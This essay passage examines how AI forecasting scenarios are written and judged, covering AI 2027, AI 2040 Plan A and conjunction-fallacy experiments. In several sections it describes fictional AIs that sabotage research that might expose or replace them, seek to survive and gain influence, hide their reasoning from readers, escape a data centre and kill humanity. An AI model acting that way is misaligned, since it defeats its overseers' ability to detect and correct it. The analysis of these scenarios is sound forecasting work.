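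The analysts now need an early event that is more likely in some of the stories than in others. METR's time horizon is more useful for this than "AI gets better at coding", which could happen in all three. In May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. If that figure doubled every four months, it would be around 100 hours by the end of 2027. The analysts therefore ask whether METR will report a horizon of at least 160 hours, about a month of work, by then. They give this a 5% chance in the plateau story, 30% in the steady one and 80% in the take-off.

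| | Plateau | Steady progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a 160-hour horizon in this story | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| New weight if it happens | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| New weight if it doesn't happen | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| New weight if forecasters give it a 60% chance | 20% | 48% | 32% |

To get the third row, the analysts multiply each starting weight by the chance below it, which gives 1.5%, 15% and 16%. These add up to 32.5%, and the take-off's 16% is 49% of that total. With the last row, the analysts can act before the end of 2027. If good forecasters give the event a 60% chance, the analysts mix the two rows above 60/40, and the weight on a take-off rises from 20% to 32%.

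The weights can then guide a decision. The £1 billion safety programme in the earlier example was worth buying if the chance of a take-off was above 10%. It is worth buying at the starting weight of 20%, but it would not be if METR's figure stayed below 160 hours, because the weight would drop to 6%. That result would be the kind of trigger that Sarma and colleagues recommend.

A single indicator is a weak basis for such a decision, but adding similar ones can make the estimate worse. Suppose the analysts add a second coding test with the same chances in each story, and AI passes both. If they treat the results as independent, the weight on a take-off rises to 74%. But if an AI that passes one test nearly always passes the other, the second result adds almost no evidence, and the weight should stay near 49%. This is why Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be diverse.

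A better second indicator would be whether large technology companies spend less on data centres in 2027 than in 2026. The analysts might give this a 50% chance in the plateau story, 10% in the steady one and 5% in the take-off. Suppose the time horizon passes 160 hours and spending falls anyway. The new weights are 25%, 49% and 26%, close to where they began, but that combination had only about a 3% chance under the three stories together. The more likely explanation is that a story is missing, perhaps one in which AI becomes so efficient that companies need fewer data centres. The calculation can't give weight to a scenario that isn't on the list, so the analysts should reserve some probability for "none of these" and write new scenarios when the indicators no longer fit the existing ones.

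## The scenario as a recommendation

Someone who proposes a treaty is usually claiming that things would go better if governments signed it, not predicting that they will. Writing a scenario about the years after the signing can test that claim, because the author and readers can look for the point where the treaty goes wrong. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction, but its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation of this kind.

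The scenario's only recommendation is to carry out the plan. The AI Futures Project says that the effects shown afterwards are predictions, so the text is a forecast conditional on the plan being adopted. A low chance of adoption doesn't refute that forecast, and the group never claimed the chance was high. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised for 80,000 Hours, the authors' estimates of the chance of Plan A or something like it ranged from 5% to 20%. A plan with those odds can still be worth arguing for if the alternatives are bad enough.

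### The plot

In the story, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down. Neither trusts the other, so they track down nearly all advanced chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and make companies publish their AI research. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when the governments halt its progress at about the level of the best human experts. By 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs, but the economy is growing so fast that a "citizens' dividend" makes everyone rich. Researchers and expert-level AIs spend these years learning how to make AI trustworthy. In 2040 people hand ultimate control to AIs, and superintelligence follows.

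Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government does what his group recommends. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably and will thwart it when that suits them.

### Looking for the point where a policy fails

AI Futures Project had described its method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* in October 2025. *Scenario scrutiny* means trying to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, and noticing where the story becomes hard to continue. The group thinks many proposals for handling very advanced AI would fail this test, and describes several ways they could fail.

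Some proposals are too vague to start a story from. Someone writing a scenario about "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI soon has to decide which countries take part and who can overrule whom. Other proposals stop too early. Many people want America to beat China to advanced AI, and the essayist Gwern asked what America would then do with a lead of perhaps a year. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The writer of a scenario has to choose among these options, which a call to "win the race" leaves open.

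A story can also expose a bad analogy. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved into new jobs, which suggests that governments should pay for retraining. But if AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers take and how soon AI and robots can do those too.

A policy may work as intended and still miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project gives the example of making AI companies legally liable for harm. It is hard to see how the prospect of a lawsuit would decide whether the committee in *AI 2027* races on with Agent-4 or slows down. Supporters of liability can reply that they worry more about criminals misusing AI, or that they never meant liability to solve everything, and the group accepts both replies. It suggests that supporters write a story in which liability does make the difference, then ask how far they had to depart from the future they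 think most likely.

Proposals also tend to rest on hopeful assumptions, such as a treaty whose members never look for a way out even though they would benefit from cheating. Interrupting the story with "what if" questions can expose these assumptions. What if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator? What if the slowdown gives China time to make its own advanced chips?

The best evidence that the method works is an inconsistency in the group's own draft. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need technology to check that both sides were complying, and much of it did not exist. So the writers added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. The AI Futures Project says this also changed its current policy priorities. Someone could have found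 the gap by asking how each country would catch the other cheating, but setting a year for the agreement also showed when the technology had to be ready.

Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on verification as not started or not on track. Yet in the story, governments go from early prototypes to accounting for nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years.

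Outsiders can apply the same test. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wrote a short counter-story about the plan's attempt to slow the discovery of better algorithms. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about its training data, and academics begin to suspect that its AI has become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the technique, and the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The reader concluded that regulators could slow this kind of progress by a factor of two at most, and would rather dismantle the factories that make the chips. One of the authors replied that dismantling them might be as good as Plan A or better. The counter-story shows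 which step of the plan its writer doubts, though it doesn't prove how regulators would behave.

### How much one successful story proves

The AI Futures Project treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. It compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates that a builder submits with a bid. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a bid without them, but shouldn't hire a builder just for supplying them.

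By the group's own estimates, the success in the story is unlikely, even if it is plausible. Friedman reports that the group sees a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that Plan A would happen to 18% by August 2026. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance that governments adopt the plan and it stays intact for a decade, as it does in the story. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

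These figures also make it harder to separate what the authors recommend from what they predict. Signing the agreement is clearly part of the recommendation, but keeping it in force until 2040 requires many further decisions by several presidents. If those decisions are part of carrying out the plan, the authors are recommending that governments make all of them well. If they are effects of the plan, the authors are predicting an outcome that they give only about even odds.

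The group concedes that the method has several drawbacks. A story mixes its core claims with filled-in details, and probabilities are awkward to include, as in "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AI. A story also doesn't suit a busy official, who needs a list of ideas that can be read at a glance. Writing concretely may make writers more confident while they remain confused about whatever they skipped.

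The group thinks the biggest risk may be attachment to one scenario, and the dates in Plan A illustrate this risk. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. By that estimate, an agreement in 2029 could come too late. The 2030 date for superintelligence was his co-author Thomas Larsen's median, which Kokotajlo considers a little slow. The group's remedy is to recommend policies that would also work in many other futures, and to write more scenarios with different starting points.

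Another critic, Séb Krier, thinks a plan like this "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the opposite. Alexander's account gives this some support, since the team told him it would recommend going slower or faster in the 2030s if circumstances required it.

A more basic problem is that a scenario can't test the assumptions its authors choose. Friedman argues that a stress test of a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy depends on. This is too strong as a general rule, because to learn what a treaty would do, we have to suppose that governments sign it. But his objection is serious here because the authors assumed that Washington would be wise enough to consent. They still had to make China's consent believable, so the agreement gives China access to American research and time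 for its companies to catch up. Friedman notes that these are the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject. Since the authors assumed Washington's consent, their method could not show whether they had offered China too much.

Kokotajlo hopes that policymakers will go further and test their plans in war games, with someone trying to make the plans fail. He told Lawfare about a Japanese game before the Battle of Midway in which the player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and the real battle went much like the game. A game of Plan A in which someone played a sceptical Congress would test the story's assumption that the plan would win consent, but the planners would have to take the result seriously.

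### Hopes, compromises and predictions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo spent a year as a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, mostly criticising drafts of Plan A. The project then paid him to write up his remaining objections, which he published at the launch without the project reviewing them first. Ngo calls Plan A an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. Plan A leaves out events the project thought implausible or undesirable, so a reader can't tell whether the project wants the events it included, tolerates them or thinks them unavoidable.

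Ngo's main example is the handover of control to AIs. In the story, the study of how to make AI trustworthy becomes a real science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover comes in 2040. Ngo would want a far slower handover, so that ordinary people could understand it and consent. He suspects that the authors might agree but think nothing slower is feasible, though he couldn't tell from the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that the authors would prefer a slower handover, and that many readers couldn't tell this either.

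The date in the title may also be a filled-in detail, a possibility Ngo doesn't list. This is Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, where he wrote that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should wait.

Ngo also argues that deciding how optimistic to be is a political act. In Plan A, governments that are supposedly slowing AI down still let the economy double every year. If the authors chose that pace because they thought voters and governments would refuse a slower one, they have published a recommendation for faster change than almost anyone wants. Opponents of regulation can then say that even the people most worried about AI are content with that pace, making a slower one harder to achieve. Ngo similarly worries that the story's focus on a race with China treats the race as normal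 and may help make it so.

Mowshowitz defends the format, arguing that any story has to choose one path and that never telling such stories would be clearly worse. He also reports that Larsen answered Ngo and pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement addresses much of the first complaint, but only for readers who open it.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on Ngo's critique that he was sympathetic to the criticisms, except for the charge that his group had uncritically accepted a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He pointed to his published predictions since 2021, which he considers accurate overall. That record is relevant because the later part of Plan A is meant as prediction, but the earlier predictions were about a world without such a plan. Nobody has a record of predicting the effects of an AI treaty between the United States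 and China.

He conceded more about the race with China. He told Lawfare that the group writes about a race because policymakers already think in those terms, and that Ngo may be right that the group should challenge the idea more. He also regretted that nothing important happens in the story before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first and would make an agreement more likely. The team had worked on the scenario for about a year without making that change.

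None of these replies settles the political question. The authors can explain in a supplement that a pace is the slowest they think achievable, but that doesn't show whether publishing it made a slower pace less achievable. Anyone who proposes a compromise takes the same risk, even in an ordinary policy paper, but a story makes the compromise harder to see because the concessions appear as events. The authors reduced the problem by including a more drastic alternative, Plan S, in which governments shut AI development down. One of them wrote in the comments on the announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

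### Planning backwards from a goal

The AI Futures Project links to the International Energy Agency's roadmap to net-zero emissions by 2050 as one of the precedents for its approach. Such a plan starts with the result and works backwards to what has to happen first, which planners call *backcasting*. For example, if no petrol cars should be on the road in 2050 and cars last about 15 years, the last one has to be sold around 2035. Readers know that its writers want the goal and consider each milestone necessary for it. This avoids much of the confusion that Ngo describes, but readers learn much less about whether anyone will meet the milestones.

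Plan A mostly runs forwards, from an agreement in 2029 to its consequences, though the writers worked backwards when they added the verification programme. They could not have worked backwards for the whole plan, because nobody knows how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo isn't sure that a decade would be enough, and the plan allows the pause to continue if it isn't. The pressure to finish comes from how long the agreement can last. Alexander writes that inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. Governments would therefore have a rough idea of how much time they had to make superintelligence safe.

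## Which details go in and which are left out

Kokotajlo wanted his 2021 essay to be more detailed than what other writers had produced. He liked the short stories about AI disasters by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, but pointed out that they had no dates, durations or other numbers. He wrote that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted. Every scenario writer has to do this, whether the aim is to predict, warn or recommend. Some invented details are harmless, but others determine how the story ends in ways that are easy to miss.

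### Finding the core claims

A writer who wants to give a best estimate for each core claim must first work out which parts of the story are core claims. One way is to change a detail and see whether the ending changes.

Kokotajlo separated a core claim from a filled-in detail in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the racing ending, the AIs don't turn on people until robots can keep the AIs' computers and factories running without human help. The team thought the AIs could build such a robot economy about a year after superintelligence arrives, whereas Patel guessed it would take until around 2040. Kokotajlo wanted to argue about that gap because the AIs' need for human workers protects people in the story, which makes the date of the robot economy a core claim. He was much less concerned about how long the AIs would then take to develop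 tiny robots and other exotic technology. That date is a filled-in detail, since people would be in the same danger even if the technology took a hundred years.

The most dramatic details are often not the important ones. The AIs in *AI 2027* kill almost everyone with a biological weapon, but Lifland told AXRP that the team considered the outcome "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs were running everything. Showing that the weapon wouldn't work would therefore rule out only one way of reaching that outcome.

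The ending depends more on a technical change in March 2027 than on the weapon. That month, OpenBrain's AIs stop writing out their reasoning in English and start thinking in strings of numbers that people can't read. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English. People would then notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

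### Choosing when nothing is likely

Some core questions have many possible answers, none of which is likely. Agent-4's goals are the clearest case. The team decided that Agent-4 would want to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid losing power. In the story, training rewards these things because they help the AI finish its tasks, and the AI gradually comes to want them for their own sake. Kokotajlo told Patel that the team had several hypotheses and "picked one for purposes of telling the story". Lifland put the probability of that hypothesis at perhaps 10% or 20%.

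The writers had to specify Agent-4's goals to decide what it would do next. In the story, a single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, but the copies as a group want to survive and expand their influence. Agent-4 therefore stays in its data centre, does most of its work well, and sabotages only the research that might expose or replace it. If each copy had wanted to save itself, some might have tried to escape or bargain, and OpenBrain could have learned of the problem much earlier. The AI Futures Project also argues that the exercise would lose much of its value if the writers simply asserted that a cleverer AI would find some way to win.

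The drawback is that everything Agent-4 does afterwards depends on a choice of goals that is probably wrong. A writer can test how much this matters by trying the next two or three candidates. If they all lead to a similar crisis, the exact goals are just a detail the writer filled in. But if only one set of goals leads to the crisis, the crisis can't be more likely than that set of goals, and readers should know this.

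### Elections, laws and company names

The team didn't have to predict the winner of the 2024 US presidential election because it planned to publish afterwards. For 2028 it chose Vice President JD Vance, although Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that the team wasn't confident Vance would run. This guess matters little because the committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027, more than a year before the election. If the vote came in 2029, the writers would need to consider whether another president would handle it differently.

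Laws are harder to treat as incidental details. In an early draft of the story, California's AI safety bill passed. After the governor vetoed the actual bill, the team wrote a version with essentially no meaningful AI regulation, which Kokotajlo described as "reading the tea leaves". The absence of regulation is easy to miss, but it is a bigger prediction than the fate of one bill, because a strict law in 2026 could have changed what OpenBrain did throughout the following year.

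AI 2027 uses invented companies, such as OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, which makes its story harder for readers to check. Readers know something about how the heads of real AI companies have behaved, who can fire them and how badly they need investors' money. They can use this to judge whether a particular company would keep running an AI that its own safety team distrusted. Because OpenBrain has no such history, AI 2027 can give its leaders whatever character suits the plot.

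### What writers leave out

Writers tend to leave out shocks because any particular one looks absurd. Even Kokotajlo told Sun that he would take off points for plausibility from two entries to his group's scenario contest, though he said either scenario might happen. In one, life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In the other, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government.

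That seems fair, but the main fault in these stories is that a single surprise settles each outcome, so readers learn very little about how the world got there. A papal speech that swayed a close vote in one country would be easier to accept, because the story would still need other events to explain the ending.

Other omissions are deliberate and useful. The Government Office for Science left new UK government action out of its five scenarios so that departments can add a policy and see what it would change. It also left out advances by particular AI models, which could soon be out of date, and focused on which tasks people would still do better than AI in 2030.

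Writers sometimes leave out a subject because of how readers would react. In the comments on *AI 2040*, a reader asked the AI Futures Project why Plan S, the shutdown alternative, didn't include efforts to raise human intelligence. One author replied that this seemed less important to them than to some other people, and that because the topic would "raise a lot of hackles", they would include it only if they thought it important. The reader objected that the extra decades could produce smarter people. If that is right, the omission makes Plan S look like a long wait with no clear purpose, and Plan A look better by comparison.

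A writer may also skip the part that is hardest to work out. Kokotajlo told Patel that he "chickened out" of publishing the 2027 chapter of his 2021 essay because it was confusing and uncertain. Readers could at least see where that essay stopped. Kokotajlo was more critical of a 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He said it listed developments for 2025, 2026 and 2027 and then went straight to a wonderful future. The post gave little detail on how anyone would make the AIs safe or who would control them. Any scenario is worth checking for a gap like this just before the ending.

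Some details stay in because changing them would be too much work. *AI 2027* kept its date for this reason, though Alexander gave *Introducing AI 2027* the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By contrast, Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the figures for computing power after writing the story without affecting much else.

### Making a large change believable

In 2025, the heads of several AI companies were predicting superhuman AI within a few years, while most people knew AI as a chatbot that made mistakes. Alexander told Patel that the team wanted to show the steps between such chatbots and superhuman AI, which he called "transitional fossils", and to make the change "feel earned", as a novelist might.

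In AI 2027, AI helps OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without it in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027, four times in March and about fifty times by the autumn. Without the intermediate steps, the fiftyfold speedup would be hard to believe. The steps also give readers specific claims to assess. For example, a reader might ask why research is only four times faster in March, when OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times normal speed. AI 2027 explains that other parts of the research become bottlenecks and that each additional programmer helps less than the one before.

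Other details make an event easier to picture but give much less reason to expect it. In the AI Futures Project's account of China's theft of Agent-2, spies use an insider's access to about 25 servers and take roughly 4% of the model from each, in pieces of around 100 gigabytes. They send the pieces out slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic, and finish in less than two hours. These details explain how such a large file could be stolen quickly, but they don't show that China would have the right insider in place. A theft by this exact method is less likely than a theft by any method, yet a reader may finish the passage more convinced that a theft will happen.

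In a footnote to its essay on testing policies, the AI Futures Project warns that people who have written out a scenario in great detail may overestimate how likely it is, because they can imagine it more easily than scenarios they haven't written.

Alexander had been thinking about AI for more than a decade when he first read the scenario, then a giant spreadsheet. He told Patel that it made everything much more concrete, that an arms race with China now seemed obvious, and that reading it "really sold" him. He hadn't yet written the prose version, so good prose can't have persuaded him. He may have learned how one event would lead to another, or he may just have found the events easier to imagine. A reader in the same position can test this by stating the argument without the story, for example that if China is two months behind, a pause by the American company would give away its lead.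 If the argument is still convincing, the story helped the reader find a good one; otherwise, the extra confidence probably came from the detail.

Some details are included only to illustrate a point. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, the Centre for Future Generations describes models that are excellent at coding but will confidently say that bowling balls float. Some lighter bowling balls do float, but the example still quickly shows a policymaker what uneven ability looks like, and nothing later in the story depends on it.

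### What would each actor do next?

The AI Futures Project recommends that writers keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If an actor could easily do better, the writer has probably forgotten about that actor.

In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain shows the government what its most alarming AI can do, though a company might prefer to keep such a dangerous secret. Kokotajlo explained to Patel that the president has the power to take control of the company, and might do so in anger after hearing the secret from a whistleblower. A president whom the company has kept informed might instead remove regulations and slow its competitors down. *AI 2027* also includes a short passage about Russia, because Russia would want to steal the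 model as much as China does and readers could reasonably ask why it did nothing. In the story, Russia tries and fails because it has spent too little on getting spies into the right places.

In *AI 2040*, presidential candidates offer increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, but one reader told the AI Futures Project that the story never considers the government simply taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies, so a candidate who promised a takeover would beat rivals with more complicated plans, and cited the past US ban on alcohol as a precedent. The objection shows that *AI 2040* needed to give a reason why no candidate tries this, though it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

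Another reader objected in the comments on the AI Futures Project's essay that leaders often don't follow their incentives, citing President Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls as policies that seemed to come from ego or whim. If the Chinese leader insulted Trump's AI efforts on television, the reader said, the two countries' interests would hardly change, but American policy might change enormously. The group had partly allowed for this in a footnote, where it accepts that actors may fail to act in their own interests because of ignorance, poor coordination or options they haven't considered, but asks writers to make the reason explicit.

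The objection is strong against treating a country as a single rational person. It is weaker if the writer asks what the president wants, since presidents also care about pride, revenge and votes. But a writer who can appeal to any motive can justify any decision, so the test no longer rules anything out. A sensible compromise is to use motives that the leader, or earlier leaders in the same position, have already shown. Writers should be most suspicious of a whim that happens to rescue the plot. Tabletop exercises also help, because each player looks after only one actor's interests.

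### Showing how confident the writer is

The AI Futures Project put two warnings about growing uncertainty into *AI 2027*. The first comes at the end of 2026, when the story stops relying mainly on past trends. The second comes at the committee's vote, where the project compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Readers can tell from these warnings which periods to trust less, but they can't tell which individual sentences to trust less.

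For 2026, the panel of figures beside the story gives OpenBrain's revenue as $35 billion and the world's AI power use as 38 gigawatts, with no ranges. Figures that extend a measured trend may deserve some trust. But the panel looks just as precise in late 2027, when the trends no longer hold, and a reader could easily mistake a guess for a calculation.

Footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements have room for proper explanations. The comment that honest English reasoning would make the story more optimistic is a good example, because readers learn from it how the story would change without a particular detail. But it is near the end of a long technical box that many readers will skip, and a caveat about a core claim belongs in the main text.

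Writers can also correct a scenario after publishing it. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to its introduction to distinguish its most likely year from its medians. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Sun wished the website had a live list of each new piece of evidence that changed the authors' minds. This would be more useful than an occasional note, though somebody would have to maintain it for years.

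Branches show that the writer considers more than one outcome possible, but readers may misinterpret differences in their length. *AI 2040* gives the alternatives to Plan A, including Plan S, less detail and deliberately ambiguous endings, as one of its authors explained in the comments. That avoids inventing an ending without much thought behind it. But a reader comparing a fully worked-out plan with a sketch will probably assume that the authors have much more faith in the first, when they actually thought Plan S might be better.

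The most drastic way to mark uncertainty is to remove details. A consultant on *AI 2040* advised the team to delete every date after the agreement between the United States and China, because the pace from then on should depend on safety research and on what citizens vote for. The team kept the dates. Removing them would have made it clearer that nobody was recommending 2040 in particular, but would also have made the later story harder to check. Kokotajlo had complained to Sun that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by the head of Anthropic, had no dates. One compromise is to date events from a condition, such as "two years after researchers can reliably tell when an AI is lying", which keeps the order and the intervals without specifying calendar years.

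### One forecast written two ways

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI agents will be able to complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of task that the best AI completes about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That length doubled about every three months. At the same rate, it would pass 160 hours in early 2027. If each doubling took seven months, it would pass 160 hours in spring 2028. The forecaster expects a date between these two, with a median of August 2027.

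The forecast covers only what agents can do, so a writer has to supply everything else. A best-guess version might read:

> In August 2027, a few months later than its maker had planned, an AI agent completes about half of the month-long software projects that testers give it. Software companies begin to hand whole projects to agents, but they keep experienced engineers to check the work because so much of it fails. They hire fewer junior programmers and lay off few of their current staff. By December a rival is selling a similar agent for less, and most companies are still working out how to use either one.

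The scenario uses August because it is the forecaster's median. It includes a delay because something usually goes wrong, but doesn't name the cause because any particular cause would be unlikely and wouldn't affect the rest. Having engineers check the work passes the incentives test, since a company that sold unchecked work with a 50% failure rate would soon lose its customers. The writer expects hiring to fall before layoffs begin because not filling a job is easier than firing someone, but gives no percentage for the fall because the writer has no estimate and readers would mistake a number for one. The scenario includes a rival because several companies are building similar agents. The writer leaves out disasters because no single disaster is likely by December.

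A plausible warning can start from the same forecast:

> In June 2027, a company that makes hospital software tells an AI agent to replace an old booking system, a job that would take a person a month. To save money, the company has a second agent check the result. Both agents run on the same model, so the second misses the first's mistake. The licence for the old system is about to expire, and the managers switch to the new one as soon as both agents report that it works. Within two days, forty hospitals have lost track of which patients need urgent surgery, and nobody at the company understands the new code well enough to repair it.

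The date can be earlier than the median, because the writer needs only a time when such agents could exist. The agents have to share a model because the core claim is that companies will save money by letting AI check AI, and that similar AIs will make the same mistakes. If the agents used different models, a reader could object that two separate failures would be a coincidence. A reader could also object that careful managers would run both systems side by side for a while. The expiring licence makes the exact story less likely, but it gives the managers a reason not to do that.

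The writer chose hospitals because readers can easily picture the harm, though a payroll company would have illustrated the same claim. The number forty is arbitrary. The writer left out an AI that wants to hurt people, because the failure doesn't require one and many readers would argue about that instead of the failure. The writer also left out the companies that kept their engineers, although most companies keep theirs in the first passage and both passages could be true of the same year.

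The writer should add a note to the second passage explaining that the 80% is only the chance that such capable agents will exist by the end of 2027. Readers might otherwise think it is the chance of the hospital failure. The writer could also give their own estimates for the rest, perhaps a 10% chance that unchecked AI code causes a failure this serious at any large software supplier by the end of 2028, and about a 1% chance that it does so at a supplier whose customers are hospitals.

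## What experiments show about stories and judgement

The AI Futures Project warns that people may overestimate the chance of whatever they have imagined in detail. Psychologists have been testing this idea since the 1970s, though mostly with one- or two-sentence stories about floods, elections and diplomatic crises.

### Adding a cause to an outcome

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a study of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in the same year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the forecasters'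 average estimate for it was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other outcomes and with 245 Canadian students.

| Outcome | Added cause | Who answered | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
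| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Each person saw only one version of each event, so no forecaster gave two contradictory answers. Readers of a published scenario also see only one version, the detailed one, and nobody asks them about the bare outcome.

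Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union invaded than to judge the chance that both would happen. People give a high answer to the easier question, and this raises their answer to the harder one. In another experiment, they asked students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Much of the effect therefore came from the connection between age and heart attacks, and scenarios are made largely of such connections.

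Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The added motive tended to have this effect when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely and wouldn't have occurred to the reader unprompted. A good plot twist usually has all three qualities. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 sabotages only the research that might expose or replace it. That claim is more specific than "the AI sabotages some research" and probably more convincing.

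These experiments show that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. The students who estimated the chance of a flood may have forgotten about earthquakes, and the longer description may have reminded the other group of a real danger. A story about AI could also raise a reader's estimate by pointing out something the reader had overlooked. But the extra detail is not a reason to judge the whole story more likely than its ending alone.

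Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that they could be "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason, separate from the effect of detail, was that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a careful plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally likely outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This is another reason to expect a story in which AI development goes smoothly to place events too early.

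### Did people misunderstand the question?

The best-known of these problems is about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. One reply is that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer sensible.

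Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the longer statement as more likely. In a medical version, doctors usually judged a rare symptom less likely than that symptom together with a common one. Asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had assumed that the patient could have other symptoms too. The reply therefore explains only some of the errors, and none of those made by the forecasters in Istanbul. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the people who judged the diplomatic break alone never saw the version with the invasion, so they had no reason to think their question excluded one.

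People might also use "probable" to mean something like "believable", so Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet that didn't mention probability. Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter sequence did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, apparently because it had a more typical share of greens.

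A stronger reply is that people do much better when they can count cases. When students were asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% made this error when the survey had 100 men and the questions asked "how many". The error rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that asking about frequencies makes this and other biases disappear, a claim that Collins examines in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. "Disappear" is too strong for these results, but a small change in wording prevented most of the errors.

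Scenario writers could try the same thing. They could ask readers to imagine 1,000 ways the next three years might go, rather than asking whether a story seems likely. Readers would estimate in how many of the 1,000 China steals a leading AI model, and in how many of those the American company then refuses to slow down. This should make it harder to rate the two events together as more likely than the theft alone, although imagined futures are less natural to count than men in a survey.

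Training in statistics helps too, but mainly when people can compare the two statements. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error about Linda when they rated both statements. When people saw only one of the statements, those with advanced training did no better than beginners. An expert who reads a single detailed scenario may therefore be about as prone to this error as anyone else.

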